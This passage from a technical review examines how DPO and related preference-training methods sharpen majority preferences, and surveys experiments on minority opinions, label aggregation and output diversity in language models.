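where $\tau$ has the role of $\beta$. With $\tau=0.1$ and an even reference, unanimous labels give A 99.3%, and a 60% majority gives it 73%. At $\tau=0.25$, majorities of 60%, 80% and 90% become 60%, 77% and 83%, which is fairly close to proportional. At $\tau=0.01$, however, a 60% majority becomes 99.995%. IPO limits the damage from unanimous labels, but a small $\tau$ still sharpens.

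IPO does not solve some other problems. Its objective is the Borda count itself, so its optimum still depends on which answers the dataset compares. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes out this dependence explicitly to study it. In an early test, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) found that training on unrelated dialogue data with either DPO or IPO lowered scores on mathematics and common-sense questions.

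### Collapse with a perfect reward model

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which minority preferences get almost no probability. The paper shows that collapse can occur even if the reward model predicts people's preferences perfectly. Earlier work had attributed it to using a single reward function for everyone, or to reward models that overfit. With two answers, a single reward function can represent a 60 to 40 split exactly through the gap between their rewards, but the optimal policy can still give one answer a probability of 98%.

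They call a policy preference-matching if it gives each answer the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}$$

The RLHF optimum at $\beta=1$ has the same form, except that it multiplies each term by the reference probability. The policy therefore keeps the reference model's biases, and an answer that is very unlikely under the reference model remains very unlikely. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the reference model's influence. A $\beta$ below 1 adds the sharpening described above.

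Xiao and colleagues measured how strongly reference models lean by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. Ten more tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make an answer about 1,000 times less likely. The comparison is therefore limited as evidence about opinions, because a model may rarely write any particular long text in favour of a view and still express that view often, in thousands of different wordings.

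Their solution replaces the KL penalty with a term $R(\pi)$, chosen so that the optimum is the preference-matching policy. For a fixed prompt, the objective is $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i+R(\pi_i))$, with the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum, $r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every answer. Matching requires $r_i=\log\pi_i$ plus a constant, so

$$\big(\pi R(\pi)\big)'=-\log\pi+\text{constant}$$

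Integrating gives $R(\pi)=-\log\pi$, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the policy's answers, $-\log\pi$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The new objective is therefore reward plus entropy, with no reference policy.

Without the reference model, OPT-1.3B stopped producing natural text. Its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own tokens, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. The entropy term rewards the policy for spreading probability over possible texts, almost all of which are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only where the reference probability is above a threshold and keep the usual KL penalty elsewhere.

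They tested this version on Anthropic's dialogue data. For each test prompt, they calculated the trained model's relative probabilities for two answers and measured how far these diverged from the reward model's preferences. The table shows their main results.

| Model | Training | Divergence | Average length (tokens) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 |
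| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Preference matching | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Standard RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Preference matching | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by 29% and 41% but was still well above zero. Entropy also fell, although the method is meant to spread probability more widely. The answers became more than twice as long. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model's probability on answers the reference model already favours.

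The target was the reward model, so the results don't show whether the models came closer to what people prefer. In the runs with $\beta=0.1$, the researchers divided the target's rewards by $\beta$, which sharpened the target. The OPT result therefore doesn't show that the method undoes the sharpening from a small $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, OPT's divergence fell less, from 1.17 to 0.89.

All these runs used PPO. The theory also covers DPO, because DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but Xiao and colleagues left a DPO version of their method to future work.

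### Controlling variety separately from the reference

Slocum and colleagues provide such a version. They start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two terms:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]-\beta\,H(\pi)$$

The first term penalises answers that are improbable under the reference. The second rewards entropy, $H(\pi)$. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the model move away from the reference therefore also weakens the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) keeps $\beta$ for the first term and gives entropy its own weight $\alpha$. The same algebra as for DPO leads to the loss

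$$-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)$$

which needs only stored comparisons. For two answers, the optimum becomes

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives ordinary DPO. When $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy gives A a probability of 30%, a 60% majority for A leads to a trained policy that gives A a probability of 58%. DPO with the same $\beta$ gives 96%.

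Raising $\alpha$ flattens DPO's distribution over whole answers. Developers usually increase variety by raising the sampling temperature instead, which flattens the distribution at every token. A single badly chosen token can spoil the rest of a text, and the DPO model began to write nonsense at temperatures not far above 1. SPL ranks whole answers by probability in the same order as DPO, so the best ones remain the most likely.

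In chat tests with Mistral-7B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$, SPL offered a better trade-off between quality and variety than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of measures. Against sampling methods that exclude very improbable tokens, it was better on six of the nine. On multiple-choice questions, the DPO model was more overconfident than the model it started from, while SPL with a higher $\alpha$ reduced the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

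Slocum and colleagues also gave another Mistral-7B model 128 attempts at each mathematics problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. They used 200 problems each from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset.

| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
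| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

On hard problems, the model's most likely method is often wrong, and more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. On medium problems, DPO's concentration on the most likely answers was more useful than variety. SPL's advantage also depended on the dataset, since the ratio that did best on hard MATH problems did worse than DPO on hard GSM8K problems.

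The settings that worked well were far from proportional representation. At $\beta=0.1$ and with an even reference, a 60% majority becomes 97% at $\alpha/\beta=1.2$ and 88% at $\alpha/\beta=2$. Keeping it at 60% would take a ratio of 10. Slocum and colleagues report that quality declines at high ratios and recommend a value between DPO's and the proportional one. In a test with 60 political statements, a ratio of 2 made the model's stated positions more varied than DPO's, but the test did not compare them with a real population's views, so it does not show whether the wider spread is the right one.

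### Should the best answer take everything?

For many questions, training is meant to concentrate on one answer. Rafailov and colleagues' example of the misconception shared by half the population applies to any factual question, and Xiao and colleagues want matching only where no single answer is correct. If everyone agrees which answer is better but 20% of the labels are mistakes, a policy that gives that answer 99.9999% probability has corrected the annotators' errors. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dialogue dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. They suggest this noise as one reason quality fell when $\alpha$ was large.

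Sharpening helps on such questions only if the majority is right. If 60% of annotators prefer a confident but wrong answer, sharpening makes the model almost certain to give it.

Even on matters of taste, following the majority every time is reasonable if the only aim is to satisfy as many requests as possible. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, always answering A gives 60% of them what they want. Answering A and B in those proportions does so only 52% of the time, because $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$. However, always answering A may disappoint the same 40% every time, and a reply that presents both options, or asks which the user wants, could serve everyone better than either policy.

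Proportions matter most when someone uses many answers together. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that asks a model whether customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. A 90% preference and a 55% preference call for different menus, but a sharpened model would give nearly the same answers in both cases. Similarly, if annotators are almost indifferent between two synonyms, a small $\beta$ can make the model use one of them nearly every time, so millions of users receive the same word.

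Standard DPO uses one $\beta$ for the whole dataset, so it can't treat an 80% majority on a question of fact differently from an 80% majority on a question of taste. Both produce the same labels, and with the same reference probabilities they lead to the same policy.

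## Do training experiments show minority preferences being lost?

In theory, DPO with a small $\beta$ makes a model give the majority's preferred response almost every time, even when the majority is modest. In real training, the effect may be much weaker. Researchers can measure it only if they know what share of people hold each view.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, took these shares from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions about global issues. They used 469 questions with answers from the United States, 219 from Pakistan and 162 from South Africa. GPT-3.5 reworded each question in several conversational styles and wrote a reply for every answer option. For each comparison, the researchers drew the preferred reply's opinion in proportion to the country's survey results, and the rejected reply's opinion at random from the remaining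 options. If 56% of a country's respondents chose an option, about 56% of the preferred replies to that question expressed it.

The researchers trained separate models for each country, first with SFT and then with DPO at $\beta=0.1$. Each model writes a code for its opinion, which is usually a degree of agreement, and then a reply. The code is a single token, so they could read the probability of every opinion from the model and compare these probabilities with the survey results. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the survey results, which is zero when they match exactly. The last column shows the researchers' own method, group distributional preference optimization (GDPO).

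| Country | Model | After SFT | After DPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| United States | GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| Pakistan | Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pakistan | GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| South Africa | Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |
| South Africa | GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |

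For example, if a survey question splits 60 to 40 and the distance uses natural logarithms, a model that gives the majority's answer 69% of the time is 0.07 away from the survey. The distance rises to 0.12 at 76% and 0.35 at 98%.

DPO moved the model away from the survey results in all six cases. SFT had come fairly close to them because it imitates the preferred replies, which express each opinion in the right proportions. The distance grew rapidly early in DPO training, so the unusually long runs of 20 epochs can't fully explain it.

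The distance doesn't show which opinions gained probability. When asked about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of people said the EU was doing a "somewhat good job". Yao and colleagues print one reply from each model to this question, and the DPO model replied "about right", which was not one of the survey's options. DPO can therefore take probability away from minority views without giving all of it to the majority.

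### What the reward margins show

Their other evidence is the reward margin, the implicit reward of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. They calculated it separately for comparisons where the preferred reply expressed the most common opinion and where it expressed the least common one. During DPO training, the margin rose for the most common opinions, but for the least common ones it was negative and kept falling.

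Negative margins on these comparisons don't by themselves show that the model failed to learn minority preferences, because a model that learned the survey perfectly would have them too. Suppose 56% of people hold one opinion and 6% another. When the two are compared, the first wins $56/62$, or 90%, of the time. To predict this, the model must give the first opinion an implicit reward that is higher by $\ln(56/6)\approx 2.2$. The margin is then −2.2 on the few comparisons where the second opinion wins. If the reference model gives every opinion equal probability and $\beta=1$, the same implicit rewards would still give the second opinion 6% of the answers. The distances in the table are therefore better evidence of lost opinions than the margins are.

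"Minority" also has a narrow meaning here, referring to the least common answer to a question rather than to a group of people. That answer can be "don't know" or a refusal to answer, as in one published example where only 1% of people chose it. A model that rarely produces "don't know" may misrepresent the survey results, but it doesn't leave out a minority view in the usual sense.

### Do opposing labels cancel out?

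Yao and colleagues attribute the skew to conflicting labels. They argue that if A is preferred to B in some comparisons and B to A in others, the two loss terms can cancel out, which impairs training and pulls the model towards the majority.

To check this, let $p$ be the share of comparisons that prefer A, and $m$ the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The average loss is

$$L(m)=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

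Both terms are positive, so the losses can't cancel. Their gradients can, because one group of labels pushes $m$ up and the other pushes it down. The derivative is

$$L'(m)=\sigma(m)-p$$

Before training, $m=0$ and $\sigma(m)=0.5$. With an even split, the labels cancel completely, so the derivative is zero and the policy keeps the reference model's proportions. Training then favours neither group. With a 60 to 40 split, the derivative is −0.1, so training raises $m$ until $\sigma(m)=0.6$, where the two groups of labels balance. The cancellation therefore protects the minority, because $m$ would have risen without limit if the dataset had left out the 40% who prefer B.

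Sharpening explains the skew better. Assume that the researchers chose the rejected opinion with equal probability from the other options. If $q_i$ is the share of people who hold opinion $i$, that opinion then beats opinion $j$ in a share $q_i/(q_i+q_j)$ of their comparisons. These are exactly the probabilities of a Bradley-Terry model with rewards $\ln q_i$. A single reward function can describe this dataset perfectly, even though people disagree. The best policy for the DPO loss is

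$$\pi(i)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\;q_i^{1/\beta}$$

The reference model had learned the survey's proportions during SFT, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)$ is close to $q_i$. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy is therefore proportional to $q_i^{11}$. For the question about the European Union, where the shares are 56%, 24%, 8%, 6% and 6%, the most common answer's share would rise to 99.99%.

Raising $\beta$ to 1 would not be enough to prevent this. The policy would then be proportional to $q_i^2$, because the survey's opinions count once in SFT and again in DPO. The most common answer would get 81% and each of the two rarest less than 1%. Matching the survey at $\beta=1$ would require a reference model that gives all the options equal probability. Yao and colleagues trained a model by SFT on equal numbers of each opinion, for a different comparison. Running DPO from that model at $\beta=1$ would be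 a good test of this explanation, because the predicted distance from the survey is zero.

### Predicting an opinion before writing the answer

GDPO separates the choice of opinion from the writing of the reply. If $b$ is an opinion, which the paper calls a belief, the probability of a reply is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,b)$$

One part of the loss trains the first factor by penalising the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the opinion codes and the survey's shares, and adding the usual SFT loss for writing out the opinion. The other part is the DPO loss with the opinion added to the prompt. The model is trained to favour a reply that praises the EU's policy when the opinion is "somewhat good job", and one that criticises it when the opinion is "very bad job". The two comparisons no longer conflict because they have different prompts.

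Sharpening is mostly harmless under this arrangement because DPO pushes the model towards near certainty only about which reply fits a given opinion, and people should largely agree on that. The other part of the loss fits the model to the survey shares, and so controls how often it expresses each opinion. When Yao and colleagues trained with each part alone, this second part brought the model much closer to the survey shares, while the DPO part did not.

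The comparison with DPO favours GDPO, which trains directly on the survey shares that the test measures. DPO receives them only indirectly, through how often each opinion is preferred. GDPO still shows that offline training can preserve the proportions if the loss contains a term for them, and a developer could add the same term to another method. GDPO added only 16% to the training time of GPT-2 Large.

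The test also covers only the opinion code, but users read the reply. A GPT-4o model checked whether each reply expressed the opinion that the tested model had just announced. For Pythia and the United States, 47% of replies did so after either SFT or DPO, and 58% did after GDPO. Since more than 40% of replies didn't express the announced opinion under any of the methods, the mix of opinions that users read could be quite different from the mix of codes. Some of the training data had the same fault. In one published example, the opinion is that nationalism is something to associate with Americans, but the reply calls it divisive and doubts that all Americans embrace it.

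Yao and colleagues ran a second experiment on Amazon reviews of 692 films. The model predicted a star rating and then wrote a review to match. The preferred answer was a real review, and the rejected one was a review of the same film with a different rating. GDPO again came closest to the actual distribution of ratings. Although people wrote these reviews, nobody compared them, and in both experiments the researchers inferred the preferences from opinions people had given elsewhere.

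GDPO also needs an opinion label for every comparison, which few datasets contain. The models were small and already old at the time, and each represented a single country. The sharpening formula doesn't depend on a model's size, but size might affect how closely training approaches the optimum.

### Training on different people's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used larger models and ratings from real people. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and a model without safety training wrote the answers, so some were highly offensive. On average, three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in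 85% of cases.

The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons and fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each new answer from 0 to 1 and labelled whether it showed emotional awareness. Two experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time.

The first of their four experiments trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and the models reflected some of this difference. Those trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

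DPO can therefore learn a group's views from that group's ratings. But each group had its own model, so one group's ratings couldn't outweigh another's. Showing that a minority loses influence would also require training a model on everyone's ratings and asking each group to judge it. GPT-4o-mini's judgements can't replace the groups' own, because it applied one standard of emotional awareness to all the models, while the survey found that groups apply different standards. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so they might not agree that the model trained on their ratings was the less emotionally aware one.

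The second experiment varied the rating scale. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models. Merging the same ratings into three levels reduced the effect to 0.225, and using only "agree" and "disagree" reduced it to 0.198. A five-point scale lets people show how strongly they feel, and the comparisons evidently retain some of that information.

### Majority votes and averages

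The third experiment kept DPO the same and changed what happened to disagreement before training.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them and round | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

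The result for averages complicates this conclusion. Averaging also leaves a single rating per answer and hides the disagreement, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, probably because an average still reflects a minority's objection. Suppose three people rate how strongly they agree that an answer is toxic, on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings are 1, 1 and 5. The majority's rating is 1, the same as for an answer that nobody found toxic. The average rounds to 2, so training can still prefer the answer that nobody found toxic.

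With about three raters choosing among five options, there is often no majority. Two raters who disagree always tie, and if all five ratings were equally likely, three raters would all give different ratings 48% of the time. The researchers broke ties at random, which may explain why majority voting did barely better than keeping one random rating.

Some of the differences may reflect how much data remained. Keeping every rating leaves the most examples, while fewer than 15% of the answers had unanimous ratings. The amount of data can't explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both leave one rating per answer.

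The outcome was toxicity as judged by a language model, and lower was always better. This kind of experiment can show that minority ratings help a model reach a goal the researchers chose, but not whether the model represents the people who gave those ratings. Keeping more of the raters' disagreement could lower average toxicity and still leave some raters' views out of the answers.

The fourth experiment compared DPO with group-relative policy optimization, an online method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Both methods used ratings for toxicity and emotional awareness together.

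| Method | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| Group-relative policy optimization | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO had by far the larger effect. However, people had rated only the stored answers, so the online method's results depend on how well the scoring carries over to new ones. The comparison also measures only changes in the two averages in this setup, and doesn't test which method keeps a wider range of opinions.

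DPO also reduced toxicity less when it trained on both goals (by 0.159) than when it trained on toxicity ratings alone (by 0.243). Training on toxicity ratings alone still raised emotional awareness by 0.068. Combining two aims in one dataset can therefore weaken progress on one of them, even without differences between groups of people.

### When one criterion outvotes another

DPO needs a single preferred answer in each comparison, so developers have to simplify richer judgements. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *LIVS*, when they fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to depict inclusive public spaces. Over two years, they worked with 30 community organisations in Montreal and reduced 634 concepts to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen residents then compared pairs of images. For each pair, they used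 a slider to show which image was better, and by how much, on up to three randomly chosen criteria.

The researchers converted these ratings into one label by majority vote among the criteria. If someone preferred the left image for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the left image became the preferred one. The strength of the preferences made no difference. On a slider from −1 (left) to +1 (right), ratings of −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9 would still produce a label for the left image. The vote was among each person's own ratings rather than between people, and it removed that person's dissenting ratings before training began.

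Residents later compared images from the tuned model with images from the original. They preferred the tuned model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. The paper gives a total of 2,200 comparisons, but these counts add up to 2,100, which is the total in *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026). Residents were neutral in more than half of the comparisons and preferred the tuned model in 70% of the rest.

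Improvement was greatest for criteria with many clear ratings, such as comfort and invitingness. Inclusivity and diversity received more neutral ratings, both in the training data and in the final test. One possible explanation is that criteria with fewer clear preferences are outvoted and have less influence on training. Another is that images rarely show inclusivity clearly. In interviews, several participants said that subtle or symbolic features were hard to see. Separating these explanations would require training a model on each criterion alone and having residents judge all the models.

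The evidence about groups of people is even weaker. Some annotators with reduced mobility were more likely to favour the tuned model, but one participant with a disability preferred it by a smaller margin than most. With only 18 annotators, these differences may reflect individual taste. Mushkani and colleagues found no single demographic factor that dominated people's preferences.

### Losses before and during training

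A minority can lose influence when developers prepare the labels and again when DPO trains on them. The calculation below treats these steps separately. It assumes that 60% of people prefer A, that several randomly chosen people vote on each comparison, and that the developer keeps only the choice that most of those voters made. It also assumes that there are many similar comparisons, that the model being trained treats them alike, and that the reference model gives A and B equal probability.

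| Votes per comparison | Labels favouring A | Policy at β = 0.5 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 65% | 77% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 68% | 82% | 99.95% |
| 11 | 75% | 90% | 99.999% |

The second column shows the loss from majority voting alone, which is also the result of training at $\beta=1$. The first row shows the loss from DPO alone, because each label comes from a single vote. Majority voting with three votes per comparison causes little loss by itself. With 101 votes, about 98% of the labels would favour A, and DPO would have almost no minority labels to learn from, whatever the value of $\beta$. Collecting more votes gives a more reliable estimate of what people think, but it also discards more of the minority's preferences if the developer keeps only the winner.

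At $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss causes most of the skew towards majority preferences, however the developer prepares the labels. Keeping every label is therefore necessary for proportional answers, but not sufficient. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the comparisons contained every opinion in the right proportion, but training still moved the model's answers away from the survey results.

Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement by varying the labels but not the DPO loss, and Mushkani and colleagues prepared labels in only one way. Neither study measured how a population's opinions were distributed in the model's output. A more informative experiment would train some models on all the labels and others on only the majority's choices, each at several values of $\beta$, and count how often each opinion appears in their answers.

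*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that majority voting and averaging both suppress minority views. In its example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, and the trained model gives direct answers. The paper adds that the losses accumulate for people in the minority on several matters, such as formality, detail and style. If 40% of people are in the minority on each of three unrelated matters, about 6% are in the minority on all three, and a model that always follows the majority would suit them on none.

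Majority voting can also enter through the reference policy. In the experiments of *BA-DPO* (2026), SFT used the response that most annotators chose in each comparison, and DPO started from the resulting model. The paper studies how DPO picks up annotators' biases, such as those about length or formatting, and not how it treats minority preferences. But the same setup would affect minority preferences too, because even if DPO then trained on every individual label, it would start from a model that had imitated only the majority's choices.

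## Do released models show the same narrowing, and is DPO the cause?

A released model has usually gone through pretraining, SFT and one or more kinds of preference training, and its developer may disclose little about these stages. Surveys can show whether such models give a narrow range of answers, but to find the cause, researchers need models whose developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy) after each stage.

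### Narrow opinions before DPO

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They compared the probability that a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it. Their score is 1 for a perfect match and accounts for the order of the options. For example, if everyone chooses the first of four options, a model that always chooses the second scores 0.67, and one that always chooses the last scores 0.

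On most topics, the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models tuned on human feedback tended to do worse than base models, which have only been through pretraining. The base model davinci scored 0.77 against both liberals and conservatives, while text-davinci-003, a version tuned with reinforcement learning, scored 0.72 against liberals and 0.68 against conservatives. The tuned model also gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as the dominant view of certain groups, and it does not reflect the view of the population as a whole.

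None of these models can have used DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published two months later. Kirk and colleagues also studied RLHF in 2023 and found that it reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). RLHF and DPO have the same optimum in theory, so these findings are consistent with sharpening, but they can't show any effect specific to DPO.

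### People's preferences and models' answers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed representative samples of people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 in total. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, three of the answers differed on one of two dimensions from research on global values. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The researchers scored each person's choices on both dimensions, then used GPT-4o to score answers that 21 models wrote to the same requests.

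People's scores centred on the balanced answers, with many people on every side. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side, and 59% of people were either more traditional than any of the models or more concerned with survival than any of them. Some of the spread among people is due to chance, because each person's scores are based on only about 14 choices. But chance would not put almost every model on the same side of the average person.

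This matters for DPO because models write most of the answers in comparison datasets. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values for only 15% of requests, and at least one expressed survival values for 30%. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write all four together so that they "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely in the same set.

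They tested both kinds of data on prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values with people from 75 countries. GPT-4o labelled the comparisons according to one value at a time, such as preferring the more traditional answer, and the researchers trained Llama models on them. With independently written answers, the DPO models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original model about half the time, which is no better than chance. Using answers from 21 models instead of one did not help. With negatively correlated sampling, fine-tuned models expressed the value more strongly than the original about 70% to 90% of the time.

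All the labels in this experiment favoured the same value, so no majority outvoted a minority. DPO failed because the two answers in a pair seldom differed on that value. A preference can therefore be lost without being outvoted if no answer in the dataset expresses it. SFT and group-relative policy optimization failed on the same data, so DPO's loss was not the cause. Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 human comparisons.

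### One answer where opinion is split

In GlobalOpinionQA, the survey collection that Yao and colleagues used, often no single answer dominates within a country. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 56.8% of 28,763 question-country pairs, no option had more than 60% support. In these cases, Mistral-7B-Instruct put too much probability on a single option when it was told only which country to answer for.

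Their correction needs no further training. A model selects the characteristics that matter for the question, always including age and gender, from a list that also covers education, religion and ethnicity. The method uses public statistics to estimate the size of each group defined by a combination of these characteristics, assuming that the characteristics are independent. The model then generates a typical person for each group and several different views that such people might hold. Another model predicts an answer distribution for each view, and the method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

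The average Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey results fell from 0.32 to 0.29 for Mistral-7B and from 0.41 to 0.28 for Qwen3-14B. Weighting all groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by population, because the larger groups had larger errors. The method was much less accurate when it used only one view per group, so variation within groups mattered. Wu and colleagues warn that invented people can reproduce stereotypes and should not replace real surveys.

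Part of the concentration may come from the measurement. Wu and colleagues report that they estimated the distributions at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling. A model that gives two options 60% and 40% would then appear to give them 98% and 2%. Averaging many such predictions restores some of the spread, which would favour their method over a single direct question. They also tested only finished models, so they can't separate the effects of DPO from those of earlier training.

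### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared these on a scale where 1 means the same. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

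These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of their answers. Neither paper collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river.

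DPO alone can't easily explain why different companies' models resemble one another. Sharpening makes a model favour whatever its own reference policy and labels favour, so two models would converge only if their reference policies and labels were already similar. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but mention shared data and text written by other models as possibilities. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes one case in which Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, involving a lighthouse and the name Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

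### Checkpoints after each stage

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its training data. The Think version reasons before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

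| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed 37% of the variety that the Instruct model still had, but only about a tenth of what the Think model had left. Two teacher models had written all the reasoning examples for Think's SFT, and little variety remained by the end of that stage. Instruct's SFT started from that checkpoint but used more varied sources, and it recovered some of the lost variety. DPO also slightly increased variety on a few mathematics and programming tasks.

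The two versions were trained on different SFT and DPO data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the DPO loss. Human disagreement probably doesn't explain the drop in Instruct, because most of its DPO labels came from an AI judge or from the rule that the larger model's answer is better.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it came from wrong answers. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the reduction remained when Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, and the rest came from the models making fewer mistakes. On one programming test, fewer mistakes accounted for over 90% of the reduction. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety, but they solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

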